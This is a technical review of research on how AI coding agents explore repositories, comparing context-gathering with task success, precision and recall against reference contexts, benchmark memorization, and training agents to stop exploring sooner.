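Agents used some of the additional steps to look around. The environments included tools that led to the wrong objects or data sources. With GLM-5.3 in Codex, 1.2% of runs used such a tool when the context was complete, 75.3% when it was ambiguous, and 54.3% when it was missing. In the sales-report task, for example, the complete version named the authoritative source, while the ambiguous one mentioned only "available sources", which gave the agent good reason to open several. About half of the ambiguous-context runs that used a misleading tool still completed the task.

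Missing goals, by contrast, barely changed the average number of steps. The median number of tokens fell from 74,300 to 58,400, but the tenth of runs that used the most tokens used even more. Some agents apparently stopped early or asked what the user wanted, while others kept working without knowing what to produce. An agent can search for a missing input if it knows the goal, but it often can't find out what the user wants by searching.

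Agents can also ask for information instead of looking for it. In the six unclear versions, 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw scaffold included a question to the user, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three scaffolds. Nobody answered these questions, so the test couldn't show how much searching an answer would have saved.

Giving an agent a more detailed bug report changes how it searches. *CodeScout* (2026) tested a method that adds technical context to bug reports before SWE-agent starts. With that context, SWE-agent used `grep` and the file viewer for a larger fraction of its early actions, and `find` for a smaller one. *CodeScout* interprets this as more targeted exploration, which is plausible, since `find` mostly locates files by name while `grep` searches for specific text. But all three tools gather context, so their total share of actions could stay the same even if the agent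 found the right code sooner.

*CodeGrep* (2026) gives an example of how much one useful hint can help. The task was to fix a bug in the web framework Django, and the bug report mentioned `oauth2`, the name of an outside package. Without help, the agent searched for that name six times. Apart from thinking and planning, all of its first 18 actions gathered context. It used 74 actions and didn't solve the task. When a separate search model pointed it to `related.py`, the same agent solved the task in 15 actions.

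*CodeGrep* presents this as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of the average saving. The short run's context-gathering share was still high, at 75%, because three of its four actions, not counting thinking and the final message, looked at code and the other was an edit.

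## Whether agents that gather more succeed more

Agents that wait before making their first edit tend to solve more tasks than agents that start editing immediately, but they also tend to run on stronger models. When researchers compare runs of the same agent, they find no consistent link between how much context it gathers and whether it succeeds.

### Comparing different agents

The clearest evidence in favour of gathering comes from *Beyond Resolution Rates*, which covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at the first ten steps of each run. Resolve rates were higher for agents that made their first edit later (correlation +0.68) and lower for those that spent more of the ten steps editing (−0.78). Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent edited immediately and resolved 15.1% of tasks. An agent with Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step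 9.4 on average and resolved more than 78%.

These correlations have only 19 data points, one per agent, no matter how many runs each agent made. The agents also differ in much more than how they begin. For example, Claude 3 Opus is an older and weaker model than Claude Opus 4.5. If newer models both read more at the start and write better code, early reading will correlate with success even if it contributes nothing.

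One Django task, which needed a one-line fix, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of gathering context from that of coding ability. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 both attempted it in SWE-agent, taking 37 and 36 actions. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and solved the task. GPT-4 also found the correct file, but its edits produced 28 syntax errors and it never ran the project's tests. More reading would probably not have prevented the syntax errors. Such errors can also inflate the measure of early editing, because a model that repeatedly redoes a broken edit spends more of its first ten steps on edits. In that case, weak coding ability causes both the heavy editing and the failure.

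A late first edit doesn't always mean more gathering, either, because an agent may start by reproducing the bug, and Mehtiyev and Assunção class reproduction scripts as validation. Across agents, the share of the whole run spent on validation correlated with success at +0.50. But an agent using the Trae framework with the Doubao model resolved 78% of tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation, so a habit that correlates with success across agents may be unnecessary for a particular one.

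Testing whether waiting before editing helps would require the same agent to wait longer on some runs than on others. These data contain little such variation, because the agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined in detail each started editing at about the same step regardless of the size of the fix.

### Comparing the runs of one agent

Ma and colleagues removed differences in model strength by comparing the solved and failed runs of each agent configuration separately. Of their 126 configurations, 119 had enough runs of both kinds. For each one, they computed how strongly the context-gathering share was related to the outcome:

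r = 1 − 2U / (n₁ × n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of solved runs and n₂ the number of failed ones. If every solved run is paired with every failed run, U is the number of pairs in which the solved run has the higher share. Suppose an agent had shares of 40% and 50% in two solved runs, and 45% and 60% in two failed runs. The solved run has the higher share in only one of the four pairs (50% against 45%), so r is 1 − 2/4, or +0.5.

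A positive r means that a lower share is associated with success. The average r for the context-gathering share was +0.018, which corresponds to the failed run having the higher share in about 51% of pairs.

Ma and colleagues also tested two rules, that an agent should gather context before its first change and that its context-gathering share should be between 30% and 50%. They used a different measure for rules, in which a positive value means that following the rule is associated with success. The table reverses the sign of r so that all three rows read the same way.

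| Behaviour | Configurations where it went with success | Configurations where it went with failure | No clear direction | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher context-gathering share | 44 | 61 | 14 | −0.018 |
| Gathering before the first change | 26 | 12 | 2 | +0.026 |
| Share between 30% and 50% | 60 | 34 | 12 | +0.022 |

A split of 61 to 44 is weak evidence that a lower share is better. If both directions were equally likely and the configurations were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight.

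The 30% to 50% range reflects Bouzenia and Pradel's concern that agents may stop too early if they explore too little and go in circles if they explore too much. Testing a range can reveal a best value in the middle, which a comparison of high and low shares would miss. In more configurations than not, runs inside the range were more likely to succeed, but the effect was tiny. For an agent that solved half its tasks and stayed within the range in half its runs, an effect of 0.022 would mean a resolve rate of 51.1% inside the range and 48.9% outside it.

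Although the averages are small, Ma and colleagues estimate that 89.4% of the variation in r for the context-gathering share reflects real differences between configurations rather than chance. Solved runs have clearly lower shares in some configurations and clearly higher shares in others. The researchers couldn't explain which configurations show which pattern. The scaffold accounted for 34.7% of the variation, but randomly shuffled scaffold names accounted for an average of 33% across the measures they tested.

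Differences between tasks could make gathering look either harmful or helpful. When a bug is hard to find, an agent searches longer and is also more likely to fail, which makes gathering look harmful. An agent that never finds the bug may do nothing but search, so the high share of its work spent gathering is a result of the failure. On other tasks, the agent finds the code quickly but goes through many rounds of edits and tests before giving up. That lowers the share of gathering in failed runs and makes gathering look helpful. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that differences in task difficulty could account for the disagreement between configurations.

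*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes one case where gathering context helped Prometheus, an agent that specialises in understanding whole codebases, and one where it hurt. In the first case, certain Django fields returned values of an unexpected type. Prometheus fixed the bug with a small change that followed Django's existing patterns, while SWE-agent and OpenHands reproduced the bug but misdiagnosed it and failed. Majgaonkar and colleagues attribute Prometheus's success to the way it gathered context from the repository.

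In the second case, Pylint, a program that checks Python code, had a bug that made it ignore users' instructions to skip certain files. Prometheus correctly worked out that Pylint applied those instructions too late, but then kept reading about how configuration options worked until it hit a limit, and never wrote a fix. The agents ran on different models, so neither case can show that gathering alone decided the outcome.

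### How the choice of comparison can reverse a result

The link between run length and success depends on which runs are compared. Within a single agent, failed runs tend to be longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were 14.0% to 111.9% longer than solved ones for all 19 agents they studied. Majgaonkar and colleagues found differences of 12.6% to 82.5% for three agents on two benchmarks. Ma and colleagues found that shorter runs were associated with success in 111 configurations and longer runs in four.

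Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The solved runs averaged 44.0 steps and the failed ones 39.6, and the solved runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%). Long runs could therefore be read as a good sign, which is the opposite of what the first comparison might suggest.

An invented example shows how both can be true. A weak agent and a strong agent each attempt three tasks:

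| Task | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 steps, solved | 20 steps, solved |
| Medium | 20 steps, failed | 30 steps, solved |
| Hard | 30 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

Both agents take more steps when they fail, because harder tasks take more steps. The weak agent's failed runs average 25 steps, compared with 10 for its solved run. The strong agent's failed run took 50 steps, compared with an average of 25 for its solved ones. The agents had different results only on the medium task, which the strong agent solved in 30 steps and the weak agent failed in 20. The solved run was longer there because the strong agent takes more steps on every task.

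If half the steps in each run gathered context, the number of gathering steps would show the same reversal. The weak agent would have gathered 5 times in its solved run and an average of 12.5 times in its failed runs. On the medium task, the agent that succeeded would have gathered 15 times and the one that failed 10 times. Neither comparison shows whether the weak agent would have solved the medium task if it had gathered five more times.

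Researchers need many runs by the same agent on the same task to control for differences between agents and between tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so they could control for the agent by comparing its runs across tasks, or for the task by comparing different agents on it, but not for both at once.

### The same agent on the same task

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), who also include Assunção, made this stricter comparison in *Continue or Restart?*, using 147,002 runs by four agent configurations. They asked whether a run's success can be predicted from its early part.

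Outcomes differed mostly between tasks, not between runs of the same task. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if all runs on a task have the same outcome. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 for the four configurations, so an agent that solved a task once usually solved it again.

The researchers then looked at only the first 20,000 tokens of each run's log. Almost all runs were still going at that point. In the largest collection, which used OpenHands with a Qwen model, the agent had already run a test in 87.5% of runs but had edited code in only 32.8%. The researchers gave a statistical model counts of what the agent had done so far, including the number of different files it had inspected, its repeated commands, errors, edits and tests, and had the model score each run by how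 likely it was to succeed.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the scores on pairs of runs on the same task, one solved and one failed, by checking how often the solved run scored higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model trained on differences between runs of the same task was also right 50% of the time on the largest collection, which had 38,447 pairs from 1,737 tasks, and 48% to 51% of the time on the other three collections. A small language model that read part of the log instead of using counts did no better.

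The result was similar on easy and hard tasks. It improved slightly later in the run. On the largest collection, a model that also received features of the bug report reached 54% after 40,000 tokens and 56% after 60,000, but only 23% of the runs were still going at 60,000 tokens.

This is strong evidence against using the amount of early gathering to predict which of an agent's attempts will succeed. Mehtiyev and Assunção had suggested that a monitor could flag runs where the agent starts editing too soon. It might pick out some of the harder tasks, since adding early counts to information from the bug report slightly improved predictions across different tasks. But it would help little in telling a good attempt from a bad one on the same task.

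The test is weaker evidence about what would happen if an agent gathered far more or far less than it normally does. Runs by the same agent on the same task may begin similarly, which leaves little variation to learn from. The main statistical models also allowed each count's effect to run in only one direction, so they could have missed a pattern in which a middle amount of gathering works best. All four configurations used open models, and stronger models may behave differently.

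### Similar success with different ways of working

Badertdinov and Golubev approached the question from the other side, by looking for agents with nearly equal success. They found 60 pairs of configurations that shared a scaffold but had different models, and whose resolve rates were within one percentage point on at least 50 shared tasks. They compared each pair on six measures:

- the total number of actions
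- the context-gathering share
- changes to files other than tests
- test runs
- repeated failures of the same action
- actions after the last successful change or passing test

All 60 pairs differed on at least two of these measures, and 58 differed on at least three. Chance can't explain this, because when the researchers randomly split a single configuration's runs in half, the halves differed on three or more measures only 0.8% of the time.

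Every pair also differed in at least one of three main measures: total actions, context-gathering share and test runs. Some of the 60 pairs may have differed only in total actions or test runs, and not in context-gathering share. The pairs do show that models can reach the same resolve rate by working in clearly different ways.

Two agents with the same resolve rate may have solved different tasks, a problem that comparing them on a single task avoids. On the ytmusicapi task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same scaffold and each succeeded in all five runs, although Claude Opus 5 took more than five times as many exploring and reading actions.

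That comparison doesn't prove the extra actions were unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 requested less code at a time, so it might have failed if it had stopped after as few reads as GPT-5.6 Sol. Badertdinov and Golubev also chose the example to illustrate a contrast, so the difference may be larger than on a typical task.

### Failures after the agent found the right code

On SWE-bench, many failures happen after the agent has found the code that needs changing, so more searching wouldn't obviously prevent them.

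All 19 of Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents failed the same 12 simple tasks, even though the best agent found the file that needed changing in all 12 and edited it in 10. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of its 12 failures to poor judgment about where to change the code or how much to change. For example, the agent might change the function that received a wrong value when the known fix changed the function that produced it. In another task the agent abandoned a correct fix, and in the last it used the wrong commands for the typesetting system TeX.

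Tasks that every agent fails are an unusual sample. OpenAI found faulty tests or descriptions in many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models still failed, so some of these 12 fixes may have been reasonable solutions that the tests rejected. An agent that found the right file also may not have read enough, because judging whether a fix belongs in a function or in its caller can require reading code that the known fix doesn't change.

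Results were similar in larger samples. Majgaonkar and colleagues checked whether failed runs had changed all the files that the known fix changed. Depending on the agent, 72.5% to 81.4% of failed runs had done so on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, and 59.3% to 67.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The agents probably found the right files more often than this, because an agent that opened the right file but edited another one counts as a miss. Still, about 33% to 41% of the failed runs on Verified did not change all the right files, and better searching might have helped some of them.

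*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,758 runs and sorted the failures by how far the agent got. It checked whether the agent had opened at least half of the files that the known fix changed, seen at least half of the changed functions, and edited at least half of those functions. The table gives the results for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and on PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

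| How far failed runs got | GPT-5, SWE-bench | GPT-5, PolyBench | Seven models, SWE-bench | Seven models, PolyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed most of the files | 6.7% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 47.0% |
| Opened the files but missed most of the functions | 4.3% | 41.3% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Saw the functions but edited elsewhere | 20.9% | 8.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions but got the fix wrong | 68.1% | 31.2% | 56.9% | 19.3% |

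On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 and the four other stronger models edited the right functions in 65% to 69% of their failures with SWE-agent, and in 61% to 68% with OpenHands. Of the 914 SWE-agent failures in the table's last row for SWE-bench, Kim and colleagues classify 39.7% as cases where the agent abandoned or overwrote its own progress. In five of these cases, an earlier edit was identical to the known fix, and all five edits passed the tests when the researchers submitted them. The agents in those five runs had all the context they needed but failed because they didn't keep the correct fix.

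The function-level figures are less certain than the file-level ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that even successful runs changed all the functions in the known fix only 21% to 34% of the time. But Kim and colleagues report that on 93.7% of the tasks that at least two models solved, the successful fixes changed exactly the same functions. Kim and colleagues also required only half of the functions where Majgaonkar and colleagues required all of them, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap, so the two groups' programs probably identify functions differently.

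On PolyBench, GPT-5 missed most of the relevant files or functions in 60% of its failures, compared with 11% on SWE-bench Verified. The PolyBench average for all seven models was 72%, partly because the smallest model almost never found the files. Results on the two benchmarks may differ because the models knew SWE-bench's popular Python projects from training and had to search less. On less familiar code, agents fail to find the right place often enough that better gathering could matter a great deal. But an agent that misses a function doesn't always need to take more actions. GPT-5 had already opened the right files in most of these PolyBench failures, so it may have needed to read different parts of them.

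## Comparing what agents read with what the task needed

To judge how much of an agent's reading a task called for, researchers first mark the reference context, which is the code someone needs to see to write a correct fix. Some papers call it the gold context. They then compare it with what the agent read, using two measures:

recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|

A is the set of lines the agent read, G is the set of lines in the reference context, and |A ∩ G| is the number of lines in both. If a task needs 100 lines and an agent reads 1,000 lines that include 80 of them, its recall is 80/100, or 80%, and its precision is 80/1,000, or 8%.

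The same formulas work for whole files, often with very different results. If the 1,000 lines came from four files, and the 100 needed lines were in three of them, the agent's file recall would be 100% and its file precision 75%.

### Reference contexts marked by people

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) applies this method to 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two similar benchmarks. The researchers favoured tasks that few agents had solved and tasks whose fixes touched scattered parts of the code.

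To build a reference context for each task, experienced developers started from the known fix and marked the code it depended on, such as the functions it called and the classes it inherited from. This took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5 then received only the marked code and wrote five fixes. If at least one passed the tests, the researchers considered the context sufficient, and a second developer removed anything redundant. If none passed, two more developers each tried in turn, and all three then agreed on a final version. Some reference contexts may never have produced a working fix. The average reference context has about 460 lines in four files.

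The researchers ran four models in mini-swe-agent on 500 of the tasks. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the lines it had used to write the fix. The researchers calculated the recall and precision figures from these lists.

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 66.5% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
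| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 69.3% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 75.2% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |

*CONTEXTBENCH* concludes that all four models favour recall over precision, but its line-level results show this only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher precision than recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most precise and solved the fewest tasks. With only four models, which also differ in ability, these results can't show that wider reading leads to success, but they show that high precision alone isn't a sign of a good agent.

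These precision figures probably overstate how selective the agents were. An agent that opened ten files and listed only the two that mattered would score well, even though it had also read eight files it didn't need.

*CONTEXTBENCH* also compares the lists with the logs. GPT-5 left out 17.9% of the reference code it had seen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 19.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 each left out about 43%. The paper interprets the omitted code as useful context that the agents found but didn't use. That may often be right, but the list is the agent's own account of its work. An agent could read a function, use what it learned to write its fix, and not list the function.

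In these runs too, reading more often didn't mean reading more code. Devstral 2 averaged 22.2 retrieval steps of 12 lines each, or roughly 265 lines in total, while GPT-5 averaged 5.9 steps of 119 lines each, or about 700 lines.

Another measure shows how early an agent finds the reference context:

efficiency = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) / T

T is the number of retrieval steps, and each R is the recall of everything the agent had read up to that step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 65.8%. At a steady pace over its roughly 14 steps, it could have scored at most about 54%, even by finding all the reference code, so it must have found more in the early steps than in the later ones. On average, 70.8% of what it read at each step had already appeared in the run.

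Over-exploration is most likely in those later, repetitive steps, though some of them may have been checks after an edit. The published table also doesn't show whether the 70.8% refers to lines, functions or whole files. If it refers to files, reading a new part of a file the agent had already opened would count as repetition.

A second comparison kept GPT-5 as the model and changed the scaffold. Prometheus had the lowest line precision of the five scaffolds (19.5%) but solved the most tasks (51.2%). Mini-swe-agent had a line precision of 30.1% and solved 47.2%. A gap of four points on 500 tasks could be due to chance, but these results give no sign that the less precise agent did worse. The scaffolds also differed in what they told the agent to list. SWE-agent's instructions were to list the line ranges it had examined, while mini-swe-agent's were to list the code it had used to create the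 fix, which probably made mini-swe-agent's lists shorter.

### Whether missing or surplus context does more harm

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead built its reference contexts from successful runs. For each of 848 tasks, the researchers had at least two successful runs by strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they kept the lines that every run had read. For example, if one of two runs read lines 40 to 80 of a file and the other read lines 60 to 100, they kept lines 60 to 80. A language model then added passages that only some runs had read but that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

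These reference contexts average 1,578 lines, more than three times the average in *CONTEXTBENCH*, although both benchmarks draw on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. An agent's precision can therefore depend heavily on how researchers define what the task needed. The average reference also covers 4.3 files, while the known fixes changed only 1.4, so successful agents consistently read files they didn't need to edit.

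To test whether better context leads to better fixes, Zhang and colleagues had agents and search tools each choose five regions of code. For each selection, they hid the rest of the repository and asked GPT-5.4 to write a fix.

| Source of the visible code | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Reference context | 59.7% |
| CoSIL, a research tool that follows links between pieces of code | 59.3% |
| Codex | 50.3% |
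| Claude Code | 48.0% |
| TF-IDF, a keyword search | 26.0% |
| BM25, a keyword search | 12.7% |
| Random regions | 4.7% |

According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, general coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code chose five regions of code that covered only 14% to 19% of the reference lines. Given those regions, GPT-5.4 still solved about half the tasks, compared with 60% when it saw the whole reference. For many tasks, then, most of the reference lines can't have been strictly necessary.

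A further experiment gave the repair model 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reference regions, in some versions with irrelevant code added. The Decoder reports that on the easier tasks, most repairs failed when the model had less than half of the regions, and success rose sharply between 50% and 75%. Irrelevant code did little harm once the important regions were included. On the harder tasks, the amount of context made much less difference.

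These results are compatible with the low line coverage of Codex and Claude Code because the experiment removed whole regions. An agent can choose a few important lines from most of the regions and still cover only a small part of the reference.

Missing context therefore did more harm than surplus context, at least to the success rate. But the researchers supplied the surplus code themselves, so the model spent no steps looking for it. The Decoder concludes that agents should filter less and read more. For an agent that has to find the code itself, whether that advice is worth following also depends on how many additional steps and tokens the reading takes.

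Precision mattered more when the search tools had to choose only five regions, since an irrelevant region could take the place of a needed one. Across the tools, the share of tasks solved correlated at +0.89 with precision and +0.62 with recall. But when Zhang and colleagues compared only the tools' rankings, recall had the stronger correlation, at 0.80 compared with 0.67 for precision.

*CONTEXTBENCH* describes two failures in which missing context led an agent to a wrong fix. In one, Prometheus had to change how the Python library Requests handles headers. It read two methods of a dictionary class but not the code that creates a new dictionary. Its fix passed that code a kind of data it couldn't accept, and 26 tests failed. In the other, OpenHands had to fix how Django handles time zones in several databases. It reproduced the bug in SQLite but changed only the code for MySQL, although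 a folder listing had shown it where the SQLite and Oracle code was.

Agents also sometimes miss the relevant files completely. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) examined runs on 287 tasks, such as finding the source of a failure or the tests related to a change. Depending on the agent, 27% to 35% of runs reached no reference files. One agent read an average of only 3.2 files per task, so more searching might have helped. When agents did find a reference file, they typically reached the first one by their second or third step.

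### Studies that label waste directly

Studies that look for wasted actions find much less unnecessary exploration than agents' low precision suggests. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,815 OpenHands runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they merged the paths of several successful runs into a map of approaches known to work. Their program flagged a run for unnecessary exploration if the agent inspected files outside that map.

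| Type of waste | Passing runs with it | Failing runs with it | Steps wasted in an affected passing run | Steps wasted in an affected failing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.1% | 9.6% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Redundant steps | 50.7% | 47.6% | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Repeating cycles of actions | 33.6% | 44.5% | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Across all runs, unnecessary exploration averages between 0.1 and 0.2 steps per run. The figure is low partly because the program accepts anything that appears in one of the merged successful runs. Suppose five successful runs each read the same three needed files and two irrelevant files that no other run read. The merged map contains 13 files. The program wouldn't flag any of them if another agent read all 13, although that agent's file precision would be only 3/13, or 23%. Zhang and colleagues would start from only the three files that all five runs read.

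Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, measured waste in tokens. They tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on programming, customer service and other work with tools. A language model read each log and marked text that could go without losing useful work. It sorted this text into four kinds:

- restating information already in the prompt
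- fetching the same unchanged information again
- padding, such as announcing an action just before taking it
- detours, which seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary

About 18% of the output tokens were waste, and detours made up the largest share of it for almost every model. The share of waste varied more between benchmarks than between models. It was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where agents have to choose from many unfamiliar tools and sources. This suggests that much of the waste comes from learning about an unfamiliar environment, whichever model is used.

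The 18% is a share of output tokens, which are the tokens the model writes, and not of the code that agents read. A 20-token command that opens a 5,000-token file counts as 20 tokens, and the file's contents are left out even if the file turns out to be useless.

An agent can also have low precision without taking any unnecessary actions. If it opens an 800-line file to read one 40-line function, its line precision is 5%, even though the read was necessary. If it already knew where the function was, it could have improved its precision by reading a smaller range, with the same number of actions.

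The detour figure is also less certain than the figures for the other kinds of waste. To check the labels, Zeng and colleagues removed restated text and padding from the reasoning of the model Kimi-K3 while it worked. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the reasoning by 41%, and the model still solved about 89% of the tasks. On MCP-Atlas, it cut the reasoning by 46%, and the success rate fell slightly, from 65.0% to 62.3%. They didn't check the detour labels this way, because recognising a detour can require knowing what happens later in the run.

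The labels also depend on what the judging model classifies as reasonable. When the researchers cut off internet access, agents repeatedly tried to install software they couldn't reach. The agents wrote much more, but the measured proportion of waste fell because the judging model classified many of the attempts as reasonable.

### Needed in hindsight

A reference context built from a known fix leaves out reading that served to rule out other explanations.

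Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of five files. An agent that opens them one by one and stops when it finds the bug will open three on average. Over many such tasks, two thirds of the files it opens will be outside the reference, so its precision will be 33%. But it never reads a file after finding the bug, so it doesn't over-explore by the definition used here. A better search might have found clues about which file to open first, but we can't tell from low precision whether such clues existed.

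The same problem affects checks for side effects. If ten files in the Auckland program used `format_day`, a careful agent might read all ten before changing it. The known fix changed only the invoice file, so a reference based on that fix could leave out the other nine. Reading them would lower the agent's precision, even though it was the only way to learn that they didn't need changing.

*CONTEXTBENCH* acknowledges that code outside its reference may be helpful and that precision shouldn't be treated as a strict penalty for reading it. Qin and Xie likewise don't treat every file outside their reference as waste, because the reference may omit useful ones.

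*CONTEXTBENCH* checked whether a different correct fix might need different code. For 82 tasks with more than one working fix, the researchers traced a separate reference context from each fix. The contexts were 95% similar, measured as the lines or other elements they shared divided by all those in either one. This makes the reference a fairly reliable account of what a fix depends on. But because the researchers started from finished fixes, the contexts would not include files that an agent read only to rule them out.

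Precision also doesn't always reflect waste. The formulas count each line once, so an agent that read the same 100 needed lines ten times would have a precision of 100%. Precision also ignores order, so an agent that read 900 irrelevant lines before finding the answer gets the same score as one that read them afterwards, even though only the second clearly kept gathering context after it had enough.

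### When the model already knows the code

A task can also seem to need less context than it does when a model has memorized where the project's code is. Compared with that model, an agent that has to search for the code can seem to explore too much.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested how much models remembered of SWE-bench Verified. Without access to the code, the models received parts of each bug report and had to recall the rest. On more than 65% of the tasks, each model produced details that the prompt hadn't given, such as the name of the affected file or the logic of the fix. On more than 18%, each recalled specific changes or tests.

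The researchers then reworded the bug reports and disguised the code. They renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. For example, Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. All four models ran in mini-swe-agent.

| Model | Solved, original code | Solved, disguised code | Actions, original code | Actions, disguised code |
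|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Renaming had the largest effect. On one Django task, an agent wrote the same fix both times but took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones.

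Chen and colleagues report that more than 80% of the additional actions went to exploration. They count "probing", or running small pieces of code to see what they do, as exploration. Without probing, listing, searching and reading still made up 78% of the additional actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 52% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The extra work was therefore mainly context gathering, though for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the result depends a lot on whether probing counts.

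Unfamiliar names could make code harder to follow even for a model that had never seen it. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model took 8% more actions on the disguised versions, compared with 76% more on the older SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it solved 19 of the 110 tasks either way. Most of the increase on the older tasks therefore probably came from losing familiar clues. The evidence is limited because this check used only one model, which solved few of the tasks.

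This complicates the earlier result from Li and colleagues, whose agents viewed far more files after the researchers rearranged familiar SWE-bench code. The agents may have read more partly because the models could no longer rely on what they remembered, as well as because the layout was more complicated.

A model's memory of a project can affect the reference contexts too. GPT-5 may have filled gaps from memory when it tested whether the code marked for *CONTEXTBENCH* was sufficient. The models whose successful runs produced Zhang and colleagues' reference may also have skipped code they remembered. Either reference could therefore be too small for an agent working on a private codebase, and necessary reading would then lower the agent's measured precision.

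## What happens when agents are made to gather less

When an agent searches for a long time and then fails, the task may simply have been hard, so we can't tell from its log whether less searching would have changed the outcome. Researchers can test this by making the same model stop earlier on the same task. If it does just as well, it didn't need the later gathering, but if it does worse, some of that gathering was useful.

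*JET* (Choi, Han and Lee, 2026) reports such an experiment with questions about code. The two benchmarks, SWE-QA-Pro (260 questions) and SWE-QA (720), ask how, where or why a Python project implements a feature. The agent can search text, view files and use a read-only command line. It changes nothing, so nearly all its actions gather context. The scaffold forces it to answer after 29 tool calls. A second language model then compares the answer with a reference answer and scores it for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, out of 50 points in total on SWE-QA-Pro and 100 on SWE-QA.

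### Forcing an answer after every step

To find out when an agent had read enough, Choi and colleagues went through its run step by step. After each step, they told the model to stop using tools and answer with what it had. They collected three such answers per step and averaged their scores. The point of sufficiency is the earliest step with the highest average:

S̄ᵢ = (Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + Sᵢ₃) / 3

i* = the smallest i for which S̄ᵢ = max(S̄₀, S̄₁, …, S̄ₙ)

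Here Sᵢ₁, Sᵢ₂ and Sᵢ₃ are the scores of the three answers after step i, n is the number of steps before the agent's own final answer, and step 0 is before the agent has read anything. Suppose the averages after steps 0 to 6 are 12, 20, 31, 36, 34, 36 and 35. The highest average, 36, first occurs after step 3, so i* is 3. Steps 4, 5 and 6 are over-exploration, because nothing the agent read in them raised the average above 36.

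In one run, the model Qwen3-8B found the relevant file by its third tool call. When it was forced to answer at that point, its answer scored higher than the final one it gave 26 calls later. Across all questions, the average score levelled off while many runs were still going. It levelled off in the same way when the small models answered from files collected by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

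An agent can't calculate i* while it works, because the calculation requires a reference answer and the scores of all later answers. After three calls, it can't know that the next 26 won't help.

Noise in the judge's scores also shifts the result. Suppose an agent's answers are equally good after every step from 5 to 29. Chance then determines which of those 25 steps has the highest average score. On average it would be step 17, although the agent had enough context at step 5, so the method underestimates over-exploration. If answers are still slowly improving, a lucky early score can make the method overestimate it. Choi and colleagues didn't have people check the labels.

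### Training agents to stop sooner

JET (Just-Enough Exploration Tuning) uses these labels to train agents. The researchers cut each training run at i* and added a short message that names the files examined so far and says they are enough. The best answer from that step follows the message. During training, the message counts five times as much as the rest of the model's output, because the decision to stop would otherwise be a tiny part of what the model learns.

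They did this with each model's own runs on 400 other questions, and separately with 1,000 expert runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, they trained the models on the full expert runs. Each cell below gives the average number of tool calls and the score.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | JET, own runs | Full expert runs | JET, expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-QA-Pro | 18.1 / 30.9 | 12.2 / 30.8 | 22.7 / 37.1 | 16.7 / 35.9 |
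| Qwen3-8B, SWE-QA | 19.6 / 36.5 | 13.2 / 36.3 | 22.2 / 52.8 | 15.9 / 47.5 |
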